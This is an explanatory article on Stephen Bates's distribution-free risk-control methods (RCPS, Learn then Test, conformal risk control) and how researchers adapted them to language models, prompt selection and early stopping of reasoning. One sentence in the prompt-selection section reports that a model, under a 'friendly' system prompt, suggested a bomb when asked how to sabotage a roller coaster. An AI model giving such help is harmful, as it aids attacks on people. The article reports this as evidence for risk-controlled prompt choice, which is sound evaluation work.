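# Stephen Bates's influence on uncertainty quantification for language models

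## What do the three methods that Bates helped to create guarantee?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far to trust a prediction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, will answer almost any question, and their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones. Many systems can attach a confidence score to an answer, but training alone does not ensure that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. One remedy, which leaves the model unchanged, is to measure its errors on examples with known answers and then set a threshold, or some other adjustable part of the system, so that there is a proven limit on how often the system errs. The statistician Stephen Bates co-authored three methods of this kind: risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS, 2021), Learn then Test (LTT, 2021) and conformal risk control (CRC,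 2022). Researchers have since adapted all three to language models.

Bates earned his doctorate in statistics at Stanford under Emmanuel Candès and then was a postdoctoral researcher with Michael I. Jordan at Berkeley. He is now an assistant professor in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, and the department's profile, *Stephen Bates*, also lists him as X-Window Consortium Professor. On his website, Bates writes that the standard statistical toolbox does not apply to deep neural networks and that he wants to "build out a rich statistical toolbox for AI models".

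### Calibration and split conformal prediction

All three methods work with an already trained model and don't retrain it. The user measures errors on a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used in training. The system has a setting, λ, such as a confidence threshold, and a larger λ usually makes the system more cautious. A loss scores the error on one example, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the average loss over all the examples the system will face, and the risk limit α is the highest risk the user accepts.

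The user cannot observe the risk directly, but can compute the empirical risk R̂(λ), which is the average loss on the calibration set. Taking the least cautious λ with R̂(λ) ≤ α nearly works, but it needs a safety margin because R̂ is noisy and the search favours settings whose calibration loss is low by chance. The methods differ mainly in how they compute this margin.

Conformal prediction, which is older than the three methods, gets by with a very small margin. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, whatever the model. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the input, for instance one minus the probability that the model gives to that answer. The user then

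1. computes the score of the right answer for each of the n calibration examples;
2. sorts these scores and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off;
3. returns, for a new input, every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (as when all come independently from one source), the score of the new example's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks. It therefore falls within the lowest 901 with probability at least 901/1,001, a little over 90%. Because this argument uses only ranks, the guarantee holds however good or bad the model is. But a bad model produces large, uninformative sets, which is why Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of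 Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in practice.

The 90% probability is an average over both new examples and the calibration sets the user might have drawn. A real user draws only one calibration set, so their system's coverage may be above or below 90%. For independent examples and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this long-run coverage, which is a Beta distribution with mean about 1 − α and variance about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With the numbers above, the true error rate has a standard deviation of roughly 0.95 percentage points around 10%. Nearly half of all calibration sets would therefore produce a system that errs more than 10% of the time, though seldom by much.

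### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Some users will want a guarantee about the calibration set they actually have. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a high-probability guarantee that the chosen setting has risk at most α. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The user picks both α and the failure probability δ, and a typical value for δ is 10%.

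The method also works with losses that measure how bad an error is, not just whether one occurred. In the paper's opening example, a classifier reads MRI scans, and the loss for leaving out the true diagnosis is 100 if that diagnosis is a stroke and 0.1 if the scan is normal. In another example, each image has several correct labels, and the loss is the fraction of them that the set misses. The method requires the sets to be nested, so that a larger λ only adds answers, and the loss to be monotone, so that adding answers never increases it.

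The third ingredient is an upper confidence bound: a number, computed from the calibration set for one fixed λ, that lies at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result on averages of bounded quantities. For losses between 0 and 1 the bound is

R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Calibration starts from the largest sets and shrinks them, stopping at the last setting before the bound reaches α.

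Although the bound is valid for only one setting at a time, the user can search as finely as they like without weakening the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the bound at only one setting. That setting is λ*, the least cautious one whose true risk is within the limit α. If the risk varies continuously with λ, it equals α at λ*. Suppose that calibration ends on a setting with risk above α. By monotonicity, that setting is less cautious than λ*, so the search must have passed through λ* and found a bound below α there. But the true risk at λ* is α, so the bound was wrong at λ*, which happens with probability at most δ.

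Bates and colleagues present the Hoeffding bound for illustration but recommend sharper ones. For losses that are 0 or 1, they recommend an exact binomial calculation, and for other bounded losses, a newer bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to the variance. Their rule of thumb is about 1,000 calibration examples for α = 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. With fewer examples, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger than necessary. In an experiment on protein structures, they had only 35 calibration examples, too few for the rigorous bounds to be useful. They used a normal approximation instead, which has no finite-sample proof and only nearly kept the risk at its target.

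### Learn then Test

The RCPS proof requires monotonicity, so it does not cover some risks. For example, suppose a system answers only when its confidence exceeds λ and otherwise abstains, and the risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Raising λ removes right answers as well as wrong ones, and if it removes a larger fraction of the right ones than of the wrong ones, the risk goes up.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement by treating calibration as multiple hypothesis testing. The user lists a finite number of candidate settings. Each candidate's null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α, so rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. The calibration set is used to compute a p-value for each candidate, which is small only if results this good would be unlikely from a setting with risk above α. Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value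 of exp(−2n(α − R̂(λ))²) whenever R̂(λ) is below α; the paper uses a tighter formula.

Testing a hundred settings separately at the 5% level would invite false certificates, so LTT controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests, at δ. The user can do this in several ways:

- The Bonferroni correction certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. It is simple and, with a long list, wasteful.
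- Fixed sequence testing puts the candidates in an order chosen without a look at the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious. It tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first one that fails. A false certificate requires passing the first bad setting in the order, which has probability at most δ.
- A graphical procedure by Bretz and colleagues generalises this. It gives each candidate a share of δ, and hands the share of every certified candidate on to its neighbours.

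Fixed sequence testing is much like the RCPS search, but on a finite list of settings its proof does not require the loss to be monotone. If the settings are poorly ordered, the user can miss good ones, but the result is still valid.

The tests don't require the candidates to have a natural order, so a candidate can be a combination of thresholds. To check whether a setting meets several risk limits at once, the user computes a p-value for each risk and uses the largest as the setting's overall p-value. The guarantee covers all certified settings simultaneously, so the user can choose among them by any criterion, including performance on the same calibration data. If no candidate passes, the method returns no setting.

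The paper's experiments use images and medical spending data. In the abstention example, which used ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. They discarded any threshold at which the classifier answered fewer than 25 of them, because an error rate measured on so few answers is unreliable. Another experiment set two thresholds together, one for rejecting unfamiliar kinds of images and one for the size of the prediction set. With δ at 10%, the graphical procedure broke the risk limits in 10% of the random data splits, so its guarantee was as tight as possible.

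### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, went back to the guarantee in expectation and extended it from "the set contains the right answer" to any bounded monotone loss. Let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 examples, using the actual loss for the n calibration examples and the worst possible loss for the new, unseen one. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, the rule reduces to the quantile rule of split conformal prediction.

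The proof compares the chosen λ with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples, including the new one, is at most α. The user can't compute λ′ without knowing the right answer for the new example. The actual rule assumes the new example has the largest possible loss, so the chosen λ is at least λ′. Because loss never increases as λ grows, the new example's loss at the chosen λ is no greater than at λ′. The value of λ′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 examples, and by exchangeability each of them is equally likely to be the new one. The new example's expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average loss over the collection, which is at most α by the definition of λ′.

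The proof also requires that the loss never exceed α at the most cautious setting, and that the loss meet a technical continuity condition. It does not cover losses that are not monotone. If the examples are independent and the losses vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is also close to α, at most 2B/(n + 1) below it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on three image tasks and one question-answering task. For the segmentation of polyps in images of the gut, they used 1,000 calibration images and set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87%, which is consistent with the theorem, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some single runs exceeded 10%, though part of the spread is noise from the 781 test images.

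### The price of the stronger guarantee

This example compares the two kinds of guarantee by how many errors a single fixed λ can make on the calibration set and still pass. Let n = 1,000, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, with a loss of 0 or 1 (so B = 1).

With Hoeffding's bound, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), about 0.039, so the highest acceptable empirical risk is about 6.1%, or 61 errors. With CRC, the limit is (1,001 × 0.10 − 1)/1,000, about 9.9%, or 99 errors. This matches the conformal rule above, where the cut-off at the 901st of 1,000 scores leaves 99 beyond it.

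The high-probability guarantee lowers the limit by 38 errors when the limit is computed with Hoeffding's inequality. A setting with a true error rate of exactly 10% would show 99 errors or fewer in nearly half of all calibration sets, so a user who wants to be misled at most 5% of the time needs a lower limit. The exact binomial calculation accepts up to 84 errors at the same δ. The stronger guarantee therefore accounts for 15 of the 38 errors, and the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the other 23.

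For a single λ, RCPS and LTT are the same test, but they differ when there are many candidates. With 100 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, Hoeffding's bound would allow only 38 errors, whereas fixed sequence testing still allows 61. More data narrows all these gaps, but at different rates, because the Hoeffding margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the CRC margin in proportion to 1/n. At n = 10,000, the limit is about 8.8% with Hoeffding and 9.99% with CRC.

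CRC needs only exchangeable examples, while RCPS and LTT assume independent draws from one source, because their proofs rely on averages over the calibration set being close to the true averages. An organisation that calibrates once and then runs the system for a year has good reason to choose the high-probability guarantee of RCPS or LTT. If it recalibrates often, CRC's guarantee in expectation may be enough. Both kinds of guarantee limit the average loss over all the examples the system handles, so neither covers an individual question.

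### Who deserves the credit

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction and published its first forms in 1998 and 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the split version in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates, in their 2021 tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues with popularizing it in the United States.

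High-probability sets have an even longer history. In the early 1940s, Samuel Wilks studied tolerance regions, sets that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Vovk proved high-probability guarantees for split conformal prediction in 2012, and Sangdon Park and colleagues built such sets for deep neural networks in 2020. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that RCPS with a loss of 0 or 1 is a classical tolerance region. They extended the method to any monotone loss. LTT also takes its testing procedures from existing statistics, and its new idea is to treat calibration as a testing problem.

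In *Publications and preprints*, Bates lists himself first on RCPS and second, after Anastasios Angelopoulos, on LTT and CRC. The RCPS paper notes equal contribution, so even there the order of names should not be given much weight. Angelopoulos, Bates and Lihua Lei worked on all three papers. Jordan joined them for RCPS and LTT, and Candès for LTT. Adam Fisch and Tal Schuster, the other two co-authors on CRC, had applied conformal prediction to language tasks before that paper appeared.

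## How were the guarantees carried over to text that a model generates?

Split conformal prediction builds its sets by scoring every candidate answer. This is easy for an image classifier with a thousand labels, but a language model can produce any string of words, so nobody can list all the candidates. Several differently worded answers may also be equally correct.

CRC's own language experiment avoided the problem because its system copied answers out of Wikipedia instead of writing them. Angelopoulos and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. For each question, the system searched 100 passages and extracted a few hundred short spans as the only candidates, so the experiment tested the guarantee only for a system that picks from a list. The loss was one minus the best word-overlap score between any answer in the set and any reference answer,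 so a partly right answer received partial credit. With 2,500 calibration questions and a risk limit of 0.30, the loss on the other 1,110 questions averaged 0.2996 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, replaced the list with a sampling procedure and calibrated that. Although two of the authors, Fisch and Schuster, had co-written CRC, the calibration uses LTT. For each prompt, the system

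1. draws a response from the model;
2. discards the response if its quality score is too low or if it overlaps too much with a response already in the set, and otherwise adds it;
3. stops if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, and otherwise draws again, up to a fixed cap.

The quality score can be the probability that the model gives to the response, adjusted for length. To measure confidence in the set, Quach and colleagues tried the number of samples so far, the best quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

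As a simplified example of when to stop sampling, suppose that each draw is acceptable with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The chance that k draws are all unacceptable is 0.6 to the power k, which is 13.0% for four draws and 7.8% for five. With a risk limit of 10%, the system could always stop after five. In practice nobody knows the probability that a draw is acceptable, and it differs from prompt to prompt, so the thresholds have to come from calibration data.

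A setting combines three thresholds, one each for overlap, quality and set confidence. The loss is 1 if the final set contains no acceptable response. Raising the quality threshold may discard the only acceptable response, but it may also keep the system sampling until one turns up, so the loss is not monotone. This rules out RCPS and CRC in their basic form and makes LTT the natural choice. The p-value for a setting is the binomial probability of seeing no more failures than occurred in the calibration set if the true failure rate were exactly α. For a certified setting, LTT guarantees with high probability that at least a fraction 1 − α of new prompts will get a set containing an acceptable response.

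With 100 values for each threshold, there are a million settings, and a Bonferroni correction with δ = 0.05 would require a p-value below one in 20 million. Quach and colleagues instead used Pareto Testing, an extension of LTT. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) had developed it in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* to decide how much of a language model's computation one can safely skip. The user splits the calibration data in two. They use the first part to find the settings that no other setting beats on both error rate and efficiency, and sort these by how likely they seem to pass. They then run fixed sequence testing down the list on the second part, which played no role in the sorting. Among the settings that passed, Quach and colleagues chose the one that best combined small sets with few samples drawn after the first acceptable one.

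They tried the method on three tasks, with models far weaker than those of December 2026. A model built on GPT-2 wrote reports on chest X-rays, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters summarised news articles, and LLaMA-13B answered trivia questions. They set the failure probability at 5% and the cap at 20 samples, and used roughly 1,500 to 3,100 examples per run for the statistical tests. Averaged over 100 random splits, the failure rate often matched the risk limit and never exceeded it. This fits the theorem but doesn't fully test it, because the theorem limits how many calibration sets may lead to failure rates above the risk limit, and an average can hide those cases. The model's own probabilities helped most on the trivia questions, where they gave sets that averaged less than half the size of those from counting samples. On the longer texts, counting samples gave sets of competitive size,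 but stopping on the best quality score wasted fewer samples.

The guarantee is valid at any cap, but the cap restricts which limits on the failure rate a user can ask for. If the model produces nothing acceptable in 20 draws for 30% of prompts, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 30%, and for a stricter limit the method will almost always return no setting. In the toy case, a prompt with a 10% chance of success per draw still has a 12% chance of yielding nothing acceptable after 20 draws. Any limit looser than the failure rate of a single draw is trivial, since the system can meet it by returning the first response. The useful limits therefore lie between the failure rate at the cap and the failure rate of a single draw, and only a better model or a higher cap makes stricter limits achievable.

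Even when a set contains a good report, the reader still has to find it. Quach and colleagues therefore added a separately calibrated step that highlights individual sentences. The loss is 1 if any highlighted sentence is wrong. Among the thresholds that LTT certifies, they chose the one that highlights the most sentences. To keep this step independent of the first, they calibrated it on all 20 samples, whether or not the sampling rule would have kept them. Both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

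### Who decides that a text is right?

The guarantees depend on an acceptability check, the rule that labels a text as right or wrong during calibration. For trivia, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer. For summaries, they required a score of at least 0.35 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. For X-ray reports, an automatic labeller called CheXbert had to extract the same 14 labels from the model's report as from the radiologist's.

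In one of their own examples, the system stopped at a report that placed scarring in the right lung when it was in the left. The check wrongly accepted the report because CheXbert's labels do not distinguish left from right. The example comes from a run with a risk limit of 0.7, so even by CheXbert's standard, only 30% of the X-rays had to get an acceptable report.

Quach and colleagues prove that if a check accepts only acceptable answers, the real failure rate is no higher than the measured one, even if the check also rejects some good answers. Exact matching comes close to meeting this condition, since its typical mistake is to reject a right answer that is worded differently. The result does not protect against a check that accepts wrong answers, and word overlap can be very lenient. For example, a summary that swaps the names of buyer and seller shares nearly all its words with the correct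 one.

Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*. Their model translates spatial puzzles into logic programs, which a solver then runs. They rejected ROUGE as a check because overlap with a reference does not show that a program works, and instead accepted any program the solver could parse. This check is objective, but a program that parses can still describe the wrong puzzle, so the guarantee covers only syntax. In experiments, the answers were considerably more accurate than with standard sampling, though the theorem does not guarantee this improvement. Calibrating on a more varied mix of puzzles did not help with puzzles that needed many more steps.

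Quach and colleagues consider judgments by real users the most reliable check. Such judgments are expensive, and the next method was tested on very few of them.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, objected that people find sets of texts hard to interpret and act on. Their method, conformal factuality, returns a single answer with the doubtful parts removed. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into small claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and the system scores each claim by how many of them support it. The system deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into prose.

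Generated text can be linked to conformal prediction by treating each answer as the set of all statements specific enough to imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". An answer is correct exactly when the full truth is in its set. Deleting claims makes the answer vaguer and the set larger, so the threshold on claims works like the cut-off in split conformal prediction, and nobody has to list the set.

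For calibration, annotators label the claims in n answers as true or false. For each answer, the user records the lowest threshold at and above which no false claim remains, then applies the usual quantile rule to the recorded values. With n = 25 and α = 0.20, the position is 0.80 × 26 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. The 21st smallest value becomes the threshold, and at most four of the 25 calibration answers keep a false claim.

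CRC gives the same number. Let the loss be 1 if a false claim remains and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold only deletes claims, so it never increases the loss, and at the highest threshold no claims remain and the loss is 0. For such a loss, CRC accepts a threshold if the number of failures is at most α(n + 1) − 1. Here that limit is 4.2, so CRC also allows four failures. Conformal factuality is thus a case of CRC with a binary loss. It has CRC's guarantee in expectation, not the high-probability guarantee of conformal language modeling.

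Mohri and Hashimoto, however, derived their theorem from split conformal prediction, using a version for nested sets by Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas. They cite neither RCPS nor LTT. They cite the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates as background and describe CRC as "closest to our work", referring to an experiment in which Angelopoulos and colleagues classified photographs into a tree of categories and returned a broader category when the exact one was too uncertain. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's method, this gives up detail for reliability. On this evidence, Bates's work provided background and an acknowledged parallel, but not the proof.

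Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, Natural Questions and MATH, a set of competition problems. They annotated the answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Across 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, the share of answers without a false claim was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation was about 9 percentage points. Noise from the 25 test answers explains part of that variation. However, the Beta distribution for split conformal prediction gives a standard deviation of nearly 8 points from calibration alone at n = 25 and α = 0.20, so anyone who calibrates once on so few answers may fall well short of the 80% target.

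The share of claims that had to be removed depended on how often GPT-4 was wrong to begin with. Only about a quarter of its biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to about 80% meant removing roughly half of all claims. On Natural Questions, an improvement of about 15 points from a base of around 75% meant removing a quarter of the claims, and on MATH a similar improvement meant removing about a tenth. Some answers lost all their content, such as an athlete's biography that was reduced to an admission of uncertainty. In a MATH problem that asked for the sum of three powers of i, GPT-4 got one power wrong. The filter removed that step and the wrong total, which left a correct but unfinished calculation.

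The proof also assumes that GPT-4 neither adds nor drops claims when it joins the remaining ones. The prompts tell it not to, but nothing enforces this.

### Keeping more of the answer

Later researchers have tried to get more useful answers with the same kind of guarantee. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, started from two defects. First, a filter that meets its target on average over all prompts may be much too lax on one topic and too strict on another. Second, when the score is imperfect, the filter deletes many accurate claims along with the false ones.

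To address the first defect, Cherian and colleagues replaced the overall guarantee with one that takes account of the prompt, and let the promised level of correctness vary. In a talk summary on the listings site Bay Area Science (2024), Cherian explains that the guarantee stays well calibrated even when it depends on the prompt, for example when it is set so that the output keeps most of its claims. A user may therefore get a fuller answer with a weaker guarantee where a fixed target would have left only a few sentences. To address the second defect, they trained the scoring function to work well with the filter. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a weighted combination of four scores together with an adaptive-level version of CRC, one of Bates's methods.

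Huang and colleagues also worked on the score, but for the reverse task of keeping every relevant passage of a document while cutting the rest. They averaged the ratings a model gave after seeing different sets of worked examples, which shortened the retained text by up to about half at the same coverage.

Chains of reasoning need a different method, because filtering claims one by one can delete step 2 of a proof and keep step 3, which relies on it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, required each remaining step to follow from the problem, accepted knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o generates a graph of which claims depend on which. At each threshold, the system deletes the risky claims and everything that depends on them. The guarantee again comes from split conformal prediction, applied to these pruned graphs.

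On MATH, the method reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition and kept close to 80% of the claims, while Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets. The coherent fragments were also a more useful starting point. When GPT completed them, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% at α = 0.05, compared with 26% for fragments from the older filter. The method's weak point is its reliance on the graphs. To save labour, Rubin-Toles and colleagues assumed the graphs were correct when labelling the calibration data. Direct human judgments confirmed the results on MATH, but the method was somewhat off target on a second dataset, where they had no such judgments. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense.

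*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among complete responses instead of editing them. The system draws 20 responses, scores each by multiplying the confidence ratings of its claims, and returns a random one of those that pass a threshold. An abstention is also included, with 10% of the initial weight. It counts as correct and always passes, so the system always has something to return.

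The loss for a prompt is the chance of returning a response with a false claim, and it is not monotone in the threshold. Each of the 20 responses has a weight of 0.045. If one right and one wrong response pass, the chance of error is 0.045/0.190, or about 24%. If a stricter threshold removes only the right one, the chance rises to 0.045/0.145, or about 31%. "Conformal Risk Control" had already described how to fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the old, so CRC's rule applies. Emmenegger and colleagues used this method, and their proof follows CRC's. They decided against fixed sequence testing because it would have required a grid of thresholds chosen in advance and fresh samples for each. Their finite-sample guarantee covers the choice among the 20 responses. For the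 model's full distribution of responses, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples per prompt.

In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, both this method and a reimplementation of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter met their targets, according to GPT-5.4's labels of the claims. On MATH, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, while the new method lost far fewer. On biographies, GPT-5.4 rated the new method's answers more complete and helpful when refusals were left out. But the new method refused more often, and when refusals were counted, the filter's heavily edited biographies scored higher.

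## How were the methods used to choose prompts and to decide when a model stops reasoning?

In the work on generated text, the settings were thresholds on sets, claims or whole responses. LTT can also certify a setting that isn't a number, such as the instruction a company puts before every user's message.

### Choosing a prompt

Developers often write several versions of this instruction, called a system prompt, and keep the one with the best average score on some test questions. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) objected in *Prompt Risk Control* that a good average can hide a small share of very bad replies. Their method treats each prompt as a candidate setting. The user runs the model with every prompt on the same calibration questions, computes an upper bound on each prompt's risk and keeps the prompts whose bound is below α. The user can then pick the one that scores best on something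 else, such as helpfulness. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works with models that run on another company's servers.

When the risk is the average loss, the bounds come from LTT. For other summaries of the losses, Zollo and colleagues used two methods that members of their group had already developed, quantile risk control and statistical dispersion control. Both start from a bound on the whole distribution of losses, which then yields bounds on

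- the value at risk, the loss that a stated share of replies, say 92.5%, do not exceed;
- the conditional value at risk, the average loss among the worst-off share;
- the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every user has the same loss and approaches 1 if a few users bear nearly all of it.

In the chat experiment, Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, answered queries from a public Anthropic dataset. One automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1, and another their helpfulness. The experiment compared 20 prompts using 3,500 calibration queries, and required 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity of at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness violated this requirement on new queries, while the most helpful of the certified prompts met it. The two prompts are nearly identical descriptions of a helpful chatbot, but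 one asks it to be friendly and the other to be kind. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the "friendly" prompt and refused under the "kind" one.

For summaries of patients' medical questions, Zollo and colleagues instead limited how unequally the loss was spread across patients. Falcon-40B wrote the summaries, and the loss was based on ROUGE-L. They set a limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient and used 500 questions for calibration. The best certified prompt spread the loss more evenly than the best prompt overall, but its average quality was somewhat lower. A low Gini coefficient doesn't by itself show that a prompt works well, since a prompt that served all patients equally badly would also have one.

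The code experiment used only one prompt with CodeLlama-7B, so LTT bounded the error rate instead of choosing among prompts. An error meant that none of the model's ten attempts at a task passed all the tests. Over 100 runs with 500 calibration tasks each, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which comes from the RCPS paper, was tighter than Hoeffding's and close to the error rate on the remaining tasks.

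These bounds assume that users' queries will be similar to those in the calibration set. When Zollo and colleagues applied a bound calculated from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones, the median toxicity was 0.00083, above the bound of 0.00078. They then resampled the ordinary queries to resemble the harmful ones, which requires examples of harmful queries but no scores for them. The new bound of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the measured median.

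Lihua Lei, who had worked on all three of Bates's methods, also addressed the worst outcomes in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), written with Zhun Deng of the Prompt Risk Control group and others. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends CRC to the conditional value at risk. It still requires a monotone loss, so it suits thresholds better than prompts, which have no order from least to most cautious.

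### The cost of testing many prompts

Testing more prompts raises the chance that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a risk just above the limit, and the user tests each at δ = 0.05. If the tests were independent, at least one prompt would pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on the same questions are not independent, and the real probability would usually be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

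With a Bonferroni correction for 25 prompts, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/25 = 0.002. For n = 1,000, this widens Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 5.6 percentage points. At a risk limit of 10%, a prompt can then have at most 44 errors on the calibration set, instead of 61. The exact binomial test allows 73 instead of 84. Hoeffding's margin grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and is 6.5 points for 250 prompts. Fixed sequence testing would avoid the correction, but the user would need separate data to order the prompts sensibly, as in Pareto Testing.

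Zollo and colleagues define their guarantee to cover all the returned prompts at once, and in their discussion they call for a Bonferroni correction when there are several tests. They do not state whether they applied one in the chat and medical experiments. Without the correction, the user can't safely use the same data to choose among the returned prompts.

### Stopping partway through the network

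LTT can also certify a stopping rule. Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, used one to save computation inside a language model, which passes its input through a stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Their system leaves the stack early when a confidence score passes a threshold set by LTT. The system applies this rule to each token, but the loss compares the whole text with the full model's output. Google Research's *Accelerating text generation with Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM)* (2022) gives the example of a concert that the full model calls "wonderful and long". Swapping the adjectives changes individual words but leaves an acceptable sentence. On three text-generation tasks, the potential speedup was up to threefold.

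### Thought Calibration

Bates's own work on stopping concerns reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer and often continue long after further steps have stopped changing the answer. *Thought calibration* (2025), by Wu, Zhou, Bates and Tommi Jaakkola, used LTT to decide when to stop the reasoning. Jaakkola had also worked on conformal language modeling.

While the model reasons, the system

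1. divides the text into steps at paragraph breaks, using the words "wait" and "but" as markers of a new step;
2. averages the network's internal activations over each step and compresses them to 256 numbers;
3. feeds these numbers to a probe, a simple linear classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores over ten steps;
4. ends the reasoning once the score reaches the threshold λ and asks the model for its answer.

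Wu and colleagues compared three scores. A correctness probe estimates the probability that the model would answer correctly if it stopped now. A consistency probe estimates the probability that stopping now would give the same answer as reasoning to the end. The third score is high when a step attempts an answer but adds nothing new. Only the correctness probe needs questions with known answers.

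In one example, a model asked to find a remainder reached the right answer at step 38 of 48. The consistency score was 0.72 then, fell to 0.48 while the model rechecked its work, and rose to 0.99 at step 41, when the model reached the same answer again. A threshold of 0.7 would have ended the reasoning at step 38, and a threshold of 0.9 at step 41.

They trained the probes on 500 mathematics and science questions, calibrated the thresholds on 450 and tested on the remaining 50. On those 50, all three models could use less than half of their reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy, and the largest reduction was 60%. The correctness probe was overconfident, partly because the test set contained questions that the model could not solve however long it reasoned. The other two scores were well calibrated for risk limits below 10% and more erratic above that. But 50 questions are too few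 to check a risk limit closely, because a system with a true error rate of 10% could easily show a rate anywhere from 2% to 18%.

On three other benchmarks, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the savings were up to 20%, and the probes did at least as well as a fixed token budget. The consistency probe mostly stayed within its limits there too, though LTT's theorem does not cover questions from a different source.

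### Which risk does Thought Calibration limit?

The stated aim is that stopping early should rarely change the outcome of the reasoning, but the calibration uses a slightly different loss. If f is the consistency probe's score when the model stops, the loss is 1 − f if the answer matches the final one and f if it does not. The risk is therefore the average distance between the probe's score and the truth (1 for a match, 0 otherwise), rather than the share of questions whose answer changes.

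Limiting the average loss also limits the share of answers that change. The system stops early only if f is at least λ, so each changed answer adds at least λ to the total loss, and the share of changed answers is at most α/λ. With α = 0.10 and λ = 0.8, that is 12.5%. Neither figure limits the number of wrong answers, because stopping early on a wrong answer counts as a success if the model would have ended on the same answer anyway.

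Wu and colleagues use the binomial p-value from conformal language modeling, which is exact for losses of 0 or 1, but their loss can be fractional. For fractional losses, an inequality by Bentkus gives a valid p-value after rounding the total loss up to a whole number and multiplying the binomial probability by e, about 2.7. Omitting this correction probably does little harm, because fractional losses vary less than 0–1 losses with the same mean, but the proof does not cover it. The printed formula also uses the failure probability where it should use the risk limit. This makes no difference if the two are equal, but it makes the test stricter than necessary if the risk limit is larger and invalid if the risk limit is smaller.

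Wu and colleagues write that a setting is valid if the test fails to reject its null hypothesis. This is a slip in wording, because LTT certifies a setting when the test rejects the null hypothesis, and their own step-by-step procedure does the same.

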